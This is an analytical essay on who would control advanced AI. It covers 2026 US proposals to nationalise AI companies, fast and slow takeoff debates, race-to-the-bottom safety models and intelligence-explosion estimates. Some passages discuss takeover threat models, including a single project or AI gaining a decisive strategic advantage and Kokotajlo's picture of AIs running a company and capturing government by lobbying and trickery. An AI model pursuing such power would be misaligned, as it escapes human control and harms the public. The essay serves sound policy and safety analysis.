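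A seven-member commission would run the fund and use its votes to block decisions that would hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. One member would have expertise in AI safety. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These aims could easily conflict during a takeoff. Because the threshold depends on receipts, the bill wouldn't cover a laboratory that kept a very powerful AI to itself and sold nothing.

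Others on the left wanted more. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict devastating effects on people's livelihoods can hardly complain when the public demands part of their companies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for outright seizure and described AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy oligarchs. He wrote that outsiders can't see into the laboratories, so they have to wonder whether the people inside are building "an extinction machine" or committing fraud, and he considered this a question of sovereignty.

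Ackerman proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Readers of an earlier column had mistaken his plan for a bailout, and one pointed out that France made huge payments to industry when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. Ackerman insisted that the owners should receive nothing. The US Constitution would be a serious obstacle to this, because it requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

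Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, opposed all of these plans. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he distinguished "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) from "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships. He thought both let officials make decisions better left to competition, such as which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He also feared that they would threaten free speech, and preferred broad taxes and general regulation.

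Thierer's argument works best if AI remains a competitive industry. Markets can discover good ideas because many companies try different things and customers choose between them. If a fast takeoff left one company far ahead of the others, keeping the government out would protect a monopoly. His worry about speech would still apply, because a government that owned the only superintelligence would have more control over information than one that owned shares in several competing companies.

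David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's "AI czar", made that worry his main objection. He warned that nationalisation would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" already under way (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He told conservatives who feared a central bank digital currency to fear a central government AI even more. He predicted that such an AI could rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity, carry out mass surveillance and make people's benefits depend on approved behaviour.

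Sacks nevertheless admitted that Sanders's proposal appealed even to conservatives. He blamed AI executives for frightening the public with predictions of mass unemployment, and joked that he could almost support the plan as a "stupidity tax" on them. Later that day, Trump spoke favourably of a partnership that would give the American public "pieces" of the companies.

Most of this argument was about wealth, jobs and political power. Aschenbrenner had expected fear of China and of AI weapons to lead the government to intervene. They still may, but in 2026 people who wanted a dividend also demanded public ownership. A government could satisfy that demand with non-voting shares and leave the companies in full control of their AI.

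### Why governments usually remain customers

States have usually left even the most important technologies in private hands. Tanks, missiles and the factories that make them depend on electricity, but no country needed a Manhattan Project to develop it. Private inventors and companies developed much of it, and armies bought what they needed. Governments also buy steel, explosives and computers without owning every company that makes them.

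Most military secrets come late in the production process, so the government can leave the early stages open and guard the last few. A stealth bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but a rival with both still can't build one without the right blueprints and engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees much of the process from beginning to end.

AI might follow the usual pattern. If it becomes a general supply of intelligence that each user has to combine with their own tools and information, armed forces can buy it like electricity. They would add their own secret plans and data, which they already know how to protect. Bostrom himself later proposed a model of AI development that relies on private companies with investors around the world. *Open Global Investment*, a discussion of that model, lists the assumption that states won't nationalise the companies among the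 points critics dispute.

AI would be more like the bomb if the finished model were already a weapon. If an AI could plan a cyberattack, design the tools and carry it out without much help, the army would have no secret final stage to add, and the model itself would need to be guarded.

The risk of theft strengthens the comparison with the bomb. The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is producing the enriched uranium or plutonium, and for a leading AI it is obtaining the chips and data centre to train it. But a finished model is a set of numbers, called weights, that a thief can copy. A rival with the weights and enough computers to run them could skip the training. A government that wanted to keep AI from its enemies would therefore have to protect the laboratory, which gives it a reason to intervene that it never had with power stations.

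The same fact makes control harder to maintain. According to the 2025 post on government control, the United States dramatically slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and moderately slowed that of missiles, but failed to slow the spread of cryptography, which is mostly mathematics and software. AI resembles nuclear weapons in that its data centres are large and visible, but it resembles cryptography in that its weights and algorithms can cross a border in seconds.

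Which comparison is better may depend on the speed of takeoff. If AI improves gradually and many companies sell similar systems, a government can buy from several of them and has little reason to own any. If one model is months from making all the others obsolete, a government that only buys access depends on the company that controls the model. The conditions that would make a company powerful enough to ignore the government would therefore also give the government the strongest reason to take it over.

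### Control inside the executive branch

A government takeover would change who controls the AI without spreading that control more widely. An American defence project answers to the Pentagon and ultimately to the president. Aschenbrenner considered this the safest arrangement available, because courts, constitutional checks and officers' refusal to follow illegal orders have restrained the government for centuries. He wrote that the special structures AI companies invented to govern themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested".

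But officers can restrain a president only because the president needs them. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, fewer people would have to agree to an illegal order. The 2025 post describes a similar trade-off. Having fewer AGI projects would reduce the chances of an accident or reckless use, but a malicious person who seized one of the remaining systems might be impossible to remove.

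Congress could try to divide control in advance. Sanders's commission, with its party limit and Senate confirmation, is one attempt, although the president would still nominate every member. A project that a president set up in an emergency might have no such checks. Most members of Congress didn't know about the Manhattan Project while they were paying for it. A secret AI project could also avoid the lobbying, legislation and public argument that Alexander thought a fast takeoff would make unnecessary. The few people making the decisions would then work for the president.

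## The view that competition would leave no one in control

Hanson and Christiano doubt that any AI project would get far enough ahead to dictate terms to everyone else, whether a company or a president ran it. They expect AI to spread as most technologies have, through sales, imitation and theft, so that many organisations have something close to the best AI at every stage.

### Why small groups get overtaken

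Christiano made this argument in a 2014 guest note for Grace's reading group. He wrote that new technologies usually spread across the world, or in wartime across one country or alliance. A small group with a better technique still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technique is good enough to make up for the group's size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its budget would then be equivalent to $10 trillion, still a modest share of world output. A thousandfold improvement would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces.

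The leading AI companies are now much bigger than the team Christiano imagined, so they would need a smaller improvement. A project that spent $100 billion a year could do $10 trillion of work a year after a hundredfold gain. But its rivals would be improving too, so it would have to make that gain before they caught up.

A small group also usually earns more by selling a technology than by keeping it to itself. The technology is worth more when more people use it, and the income pays for further research. In a war, selling could strengthen an enemy, but Christiano expected allies to share with one another until at most a handful of factions remained. Grace gave the example of writing. A lone inventor might reasonably have seen it as a way to become much cleverer than everyone else, but would have had no one to write to, and Grace thought keeping it secret to seize power would probably have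 been a mistake.

One of Grace's readers objected that a project needn't outproduce the rest of the world if it can steal from others, or if it only has to defeat their armies. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, which also requires a lot of equipment and personnel. He did see one way for a tiny company to become dominant. If AI research suddenly turned out to be worth far more than anything else, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent. He thought this unlikely, because it would have to take everyone by surprise.

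Rivals can catch up only if the first useful AI isn't already powerful enough to stop them. Christiano thought it wouldn't be, because somebody would have built a slightly worse version earlier, and that version would also have been very useful. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* lists ships, computers and chess programs among his examples of steady improvement. Yudkowsky gave examples of sudden progress. The Wright brothers didn't succeed by taking a plane that couldn't fly and making its wings four times as long, and nobody had a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

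Alexander thought people could find an analogy for any conclusion they wanted, but he thought Christiano had a good answer to Yudkowsky's comparison between chimpanzees and people. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so a small change could greatly improve that ability. Alexander compared this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, its sales jump overnight. AI companies, by contrast, are always looking for ways to make their products more useful, so they are unlikely to overlook an easy change that would make one ten times better.

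In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson made his case with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart never said his team might take over the world, and it came nowhere near doing so. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones,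 and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his tools did too little to speed up their own improvement. A better mouse makes an engineer slightly faster, but a better AI can take over the engineer's work. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would build on their own successes any more than teams of people with tools do.

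Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap tends to be larger when winning once makes it easier to win again or when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when competitors buy from one another, follow the same standards or learn each other's secrets. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier great innovations mainly because information had begun to leak much more easily. Governments can change some of these conditions. The security rules that Aschenbrenner wanted would make it harder for China to copy the leading American project, but also harder for other American companies, which would make a single winner more likely.

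Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a passage in which Hanson gave 15 reasons to doubt that a small team could suddenly outgrow the world economy. He wrote that the idea looked "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot". He also repeated his view that the overall design of AI systems matters only modestly, and added that proposals for new designs were increasingly rare. A reader complained that the works Hanson cited didn't support such strong assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

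A year later, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It made a very large difference, but they published it, and OpenAI and many others built on it. Hanson seems to have been wrong about how much a new design could matter, but right that good ideas spread.

### What governments could do with the extra years

In a slow takeoff, governments would have both time and evidence. Officials could test AI that was slightly below human level, see how it went wrong, and write rules for the problems they found. Weaker AI would already be in wide use, including in government, so officials and voters would know from experience what it could do.

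Alexander still saw "no real locus of control", because any one government measure would affect only part of the competition. A national law doesn't bind companies abroad, an agreement among three developers doesn't bind a fourth, and a country that slows its own industry may lose customers and influence to one that doesn't. Someone who wanted a better outcome would have many opportunities to help but no single decision-maker to persuade, whereas in a fast takeoff there might be only one team to persuade and hardly any time to do it.

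The extra years might also be less useful than they sound. To explain Yudkowsky's view, Alexander imagined an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but which people can measure only vaguely. In the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal saying it seems to be improving. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. The AI's IQ triples in both years, but most governments would react only to the second. Christiano himself thought a slow takeoff might last only a few years, which people could easily waste unless they prepared in advance.

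### How a race reduces safety

Competition can produce a result that none of the competitors wants. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of teams racing to create the first AI. It has these variables:

- The number of teams is n.
- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
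- Safety effort, s, is each team's own choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Hostility, e, is how much each team minds another team's success. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions when µ is small.

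Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety to 0.79 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Because its AI would probably work, this adds about 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 to its expected payoff. The extra risk subtracts 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, because the risk matters to the team only if it wins. The team therefore cuts safety, and its rival does the same.

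In general, a small cut in safety gains a team se/µ per unit cut and loses it 1/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), which is 0.5 in this example. At that point neither team gains by cutting further, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

The result also depends on what the teams know. With µ still at 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
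|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The percentages show how the risk changes, but they aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the real value of µ. The risk always falls as hostility falls, and it usually rises as more teams join. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With µ at 6 and hostility at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

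Surprisingly, the race in this model is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions most, since it has little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions if a rival is close behind. At full hostility, a leader 0.2 ahead of its nearest rival in capability chooses a safety level of only 0.2, while a leader a full point ahead can choose complete safety.

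This gives some support to Alexander's hope that a project with a commanding lead would do things properly, because it wouldn't have to rush. But such a project could still make mistakes, which the model leaves out by assuming that a team can be completely safe if it chooses to be.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They note that keeping capabilities secret can make trust harder to build. A national project like Aschenbrenner's would merge the American teams, but it might leave two very hostile teams, the United States and China. In the table, going from five teams to two at full hostility only reduces the risk from 83 to 67 per cent when capabilities are public.

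The model fits a fast takeoff better than a slow one, because it assumes that the first AI ends the race. If Christiano is right, developers will release many generations of AI, and customers, courts and regulators will be able to punish a careless company before the next generation. The companies would still have a reason to cut corners with each generation.

The model also leaves out government. If a government required both teams in the first example to choose complete safety, each would still win half the time, but its AI would always work, so its chance of a successful project would double from 25 to 50 per cent. Both teams would be better off under this rule, though neither would choose complete safety on its own.

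### Rivals asking to slow down together

In 2026 people at rival AI companies did ask for a joint slowdown. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

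A few companies might have difficulty arranging this among themselves, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

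Even if the subscribers lose, the suit gives the companies a reason to be careful about discussing with one another how fast to go. Hanson listed antitrust action among the things that could stop a few competitors from winning too much, but here antitrust law may make it harder for the leaders to stop racing. Each company can slow down alone and risk losing its place, or they can ask the government to permit an agreement or impose a rule on all of them.

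An American rule would still not cover developers abroad. None of the four executives runs a Chinese company, and an American slowdown that China didn't join would give Chinese developers time to catch up. This is why the employees' request for an international effort matters, although such an effort would be much harder to arrange than an American rule.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

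Competition could also take control away from people altogether, even if no company, government or AI tried to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

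In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas benefit from providing it, and they can pay for it because they also do work that somebody wants. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, wages would no longer give most people money to spend, and businesses would have less reason to produce what those people want.

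Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this change. Suppose one company lets AI choose its suppliers and investments, and its rival has people check every decision. If the AI's decisions are better and faster, the rival loses business until it drops the checks or closes. Employers must also follow labour laws and pay taxes on human workers, but few such rules apply to AI. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, they stop training for it, which makes employers more dependent on AI.

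Governments might not correct the problem, because they would be changing too. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want than one that depends on their labour. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of that money to influence politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that using one system, such as the state, to protect people's place in another, such as the economy, may fail.

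In the milder version, people live comfortably on investments or government payments while AI makes more and more of the decisions. The economy grows quickly, so little seems wrong. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Either could happen even if every AI did what its owner wanted, because the owners would be competing with each other. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

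The main objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this scenario and a similar one for including feedback that makes matters worse but no opposition that could slow or reverse the trend. Both therefore describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful resistance. Jedlička considers this implausible because people respond to what they expect a technology to do, before it has its full effect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause even a sound bank to fail, by making customers withdraw their money. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI might cause a social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the AI exists.

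The 2026 American argument over nationalisation looks like an early case of this. Most people still had their jobs when Sanders proposed taking half of the largest AI companies' shares, and Sacks blamed the proposal's appeal on executives' predictions of mass unemployment.

But resistance can fail. Kulveit and colleagues say it isn't certain that people would notice the danger and work together to stop it. They expect those who resist the pressure to adopt AI to lose out eventually to those who don't. Strikes and boycotts work only while companies need workers and customers, so people would have the most power to resist early on, when they had the least evidence of harm. If Jedlička is right that people react to what they expect, they may act in time, and a slower takeoff would make that easier.

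### Kokotajlo's challenge

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that even a slow takeoff might not keep power divided. In a 2019 post that AI Impacts republished, he assumed that Christiano was right and that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project, or a single AI, could take over the world if it chose to.

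He thought the Germany of 1939 could have defeated every other country combined if it had travelled back to 1910, so a 30-year lead in technology was enough for world domination in the industrial age. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common between technology projects today.

Rival powers kept each other in check during the Industrial Revolution, but Kokotajlo thought this was because their secrets got out. Britain tried to stop its new machines from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans. One company can guard its secrets better than a whole economy can, and it would have to do so for only a few years. Kokotajlo also expected investors or a government to support the company while it kept its best AI off the market.

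Christiano replied that a company that refused to sell would have less money than its competitors and would fall behind them. In a very fast-growing economy this could happen quickly, and investors who were rich one year might be relatively poor a few years later. But he accepted that a major country could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily.

A few months later, Kokotajlo described a different fault in his own argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). His "big mistake", he wrote, was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in calendar time. Suppose the first project has 30 ideas that the second lacks, and the second gains 10 ideas a year, so the first is three years ahead. If general progress then becomes ten times faster, the second project gains 100 ideas a year and needs less than four months to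 gain those 30. To stay three years ahead, the first project would need a lead of 300 ideas.

Kokotajlo compared the projects to two cars speeding up as they join a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each car's speed depends only on its own engine, the distance between them grows but the gap stays at three seconds. This represents two projects that keep all their discoveries secret. Discoveries that everyone can use are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides nine-tenths of the leading car's acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

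If a project makes only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. A reader of the review thought the main claim of the 2019 post survived, and Kokotajlo agreed that a slow takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage. But he said the correction overturned his main argument for that claim and led to something close to the opposite conclusion, that the more widely progress is spread among projects, the less likely one of them is to gain a decisive advantage.

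Kokotajlo still believed, as in the original argument, that a 30-year lead would have been enough in the industrial age, that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs, and that leads of four months to three years are common. He also agreed with a reader who suggested that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as AI research. A company could then build up far more secret ideas before any got out. He didn't know whether this would outweigh the effect he had missed.

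In his review, Kokotajlo also rejected the idea that a company would fight the United States. He thought a company was more likely to gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, all with AI's help, and he usually imagined that AIs had already taken over the company.

Most importantly, the correction matters less if research isn't widely spread. Kokotajlo guessed that one company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He didn't derive that figure from his model. The reasoning behind it is that a company that does much of the world's research, and keeps the results secret, depends less on discoveries that its rivals can use too.

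## How large a lead could become

Kokotajlo's correction would matter less for a project whose own AI did most of its research. How far it could pull ahead would depend on how much the AI sped up that research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues estimated that once AI does all the work of AI research, progress could be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimate allows for ideas becoming harder to find, but it assumes nothing else holds the research back.

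### The feedback loop and r

The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could run between 2 million and 200 million AI researchers if AI matched the best human researchers and needed no more computing power than it does now. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person one working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers.

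These AI researchers would then improve the AI. If they made it twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many researchers, who would improve it again. But each improvement would use up some of the easier ideas. The returns to research effort, r, measure which effect is stronger, and the two cancel out when r equals 1.

Chan and colleagues write this as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software quality and E is research effort. A higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a higher λ means extra researchers add more. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time only if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r = λ/β being greater than 1.

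Their values come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which counted research papers in three fields and compared them with how quickly each field's software had become more efficient. The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The ranges considered 90 per cent likely are much wider, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1.

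Averaging across the fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does now. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the ninth about two weeks. The nine doublings take 17 months in total, and by then a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

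The λ in this calculation is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, a tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

The data have other problems. Language models use techniques from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work behind them. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period, and some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from bigger computers, which would make r look too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r look too low.

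Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold.

### What faster research does to a lead

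Suppose two projects follow the same path, with the second four months behind. The leader's speed rises exponentially from today's pace to ten times that over 18 months. This is an illustration, not a forecast. After t years the leader's speed is 10^(t/1.5), and adding up its progress gives these figures, in years of progress at today's pace:

| Months since the leader began to speed up | Leader's speed | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
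|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 10 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The rival is still four months behind, but the capability gap has grown from four months of progress at today's rate to 2.6 years. For comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out about 2.7 years after the first version of GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. GPT-4 scores 126 and Gemini 3 Pro scores 153 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale that combines many tests of AI.

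In this example, the gap always equals the progress the leader made in the last four months. A constant tenfold speed would therefore produce a gap of 3.3 years, even without further acceleration. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) makes a similar point about danger. If AI made research ten times faster, the world would get a decade of progress every year without any explosion in the mathematical sense.

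The size of the lead also depends on when the acceleration comes. The curve that Chan and colleagues use rises slowly at first and then very steeply. When the leader reaches tenfold speed on that curve, the rival is behind by about 1.8 years of progress at today's pace. One month later, if nothing intervenes, the gap is about 2.7 years.

If r is below 1, the gap grows and then shrinks. Suppose automation triples the speed of research at first, but the boost fades as ideas become harder to find. The rival falls behind by at most one year of progress at today's pace, and the gap returns to about four months once the leader's research slows to today's speed.

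The rival could close the 2.6-year gap at once by stealing the leader's newest model in month 18, if it had enough computers to run it. If the stolen model were a month old, the rival would still be behind by about nine months of progress at today's pace, because the leader is advancing so quickly. To keep up, the rival would need to keep stealing new models or use the stolen one to speed up its own research.

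Unequal computing power can make the lead grow in calendar time too. A rival with half the leader's computing power could run only half as many AI researchers. If that halved its speed, it would need 36 months to make the progress the leader made in 18. The original four-month lead would grow to 22 months.

### What could slow the research down

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and a company could multiply its researchers much faster than its data centres. Ho and Whitfill considered a formula in which effort depends two-thirds on computing power and one-third on labour. If computing power stays fixed, only the labour part grows, and every estimate of r has to be divided by three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 then becomes 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low to sustain the explosion.

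It is still uncertain whether labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two models. In one, researchers and computing power could largely replace each other. In the other, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems, extra researchers could do little without more computing power. The disagreement is partly about whether an experiment on a small AI system can predict what will work on a large one. Researchers can already make some predictions of this kind, and AI might make better ones.

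Even a firm limit on the speed of software progress might not protect the rival. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a standard economic formula in which labour and computing power are poor substitutes. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold (exactly 0.5^(−5), or 32, if the two inputs have equal weights). But at 30 times today's speed, a four-month lead would be worth ten years of progress at today's rate.

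Such limits also depend on the starting point. One critic imagined a laboratory with today's computers and a single, very slow researcher. The same formula would put a similar limit on what billions of much faster researchers could add to that laboratory. If today's laboratories are also short of good researchers, AI could speed them up by more than the formula suggests.

A shortage of computing power would favour the companies that can buy the most. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its computing costs are growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If experiments become the main constraint, a company could build a lead by outspending its rivals, even without the best ideas.

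Data might run short too. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. AI can generate its own training material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can quickly check whether an answer works, but in biology a test may take weeks in a laboratory. The leading project could therefore have an enormous advantage in AI research and a much smaller one in medicine or weapons.

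A few tasks that AI can't do could also hold up all the others. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the remaining tenth, research would be only ten times faster. Chan and colleagues point to theoretical work suggesting that automating research fast enough, including hardware research, could still produce an explosion. They have no data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

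Some steps take time however many researchers are available. Training a leading model can take three months or more. At ten times today's speed, developers would make more than two years of today's progress in that time. To sustain that pace, training runs would have to become much shorter or matter much less. Developers can already improve a finished model without training a new one from scratch, but nobody knows how much they can improve it this way.

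### Ord on generations, Thorstad on growth

Ord focuses on these delays, and calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the "generation time". The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, so when r is above 1, capability becomes infinite on a particular date. Nobody expects that to happen literally, but the equations can make progress in the last months before that date look explosive.

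Real AI systems improve in steps, from one generation to the next. Ord proves that if the time between generations can't fall below some minimum, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For capability to become infinite in a finite time, the generations would have to keep getting shorter, fast enough that their total length stayed finite.

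He illustrates this with a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they make the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. After four years their speed is infinite. A rival four months behind would have completed only three doublings by then. If no doubling could take less than six months, the leader would have completed four, one more than the rival.

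Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. He expects growth to accelerate while AI shortens each generation, then to continue at a fast but constant rate once generations can't get any shorter. He expects it to level off eventually, perhaps because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data.

A rival following the same path would fall proportionally further behind only while the growth rate was rising. Once the rate was constant, the ratio between the two projects' capabilities would stay the same. If capability doubled every month, for example, a rival four months behind would stay at one-sixteenth of the leader's level. The rival would catch up as growth levelled off, unless the leader had already used its advantage to stop it. Ord's argument doesn't show how long the leader would have to act.

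The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion would happen. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, which its supporters haven't provided. He argues that research gets harder as people use up the good ideas, that a single slow step can hold back a whole process, and that computers face physical limits. He also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources that go into it. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance at games such as chess has risen roughly in a straight line.

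The estimates of r partly address the objection that ideas get harder to find, because they measure how quickly this happens. They don't address the objection about slow steps, which makes Ho and Whitfill doubt their own results. The chess example is weaker than it looks because players' ratings are on a logarithmic scale. As Ord points out, a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

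Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* gives a more practical reason for doubt. AI systems such as AlphaGo went furthest beyond human ability in games, where the rules defined the AI's whole environment. AI research is much messier and gives weaker signals about what works. AI may become far better than people at finding bugs while the software it works on remains subject to much the same constraints as before.

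### How far apart the developers are

The four-month gap in the worked example is realistic for developers just behind the leaders. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed models on average, a difference of 8 points on its index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 152. Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly higher the previous November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in the same month as Kimi.

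These scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's ranges for the two models overlap, running from 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and from 156 to 167 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The gap also varies by subject. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which matters more to a government than most subjects do.

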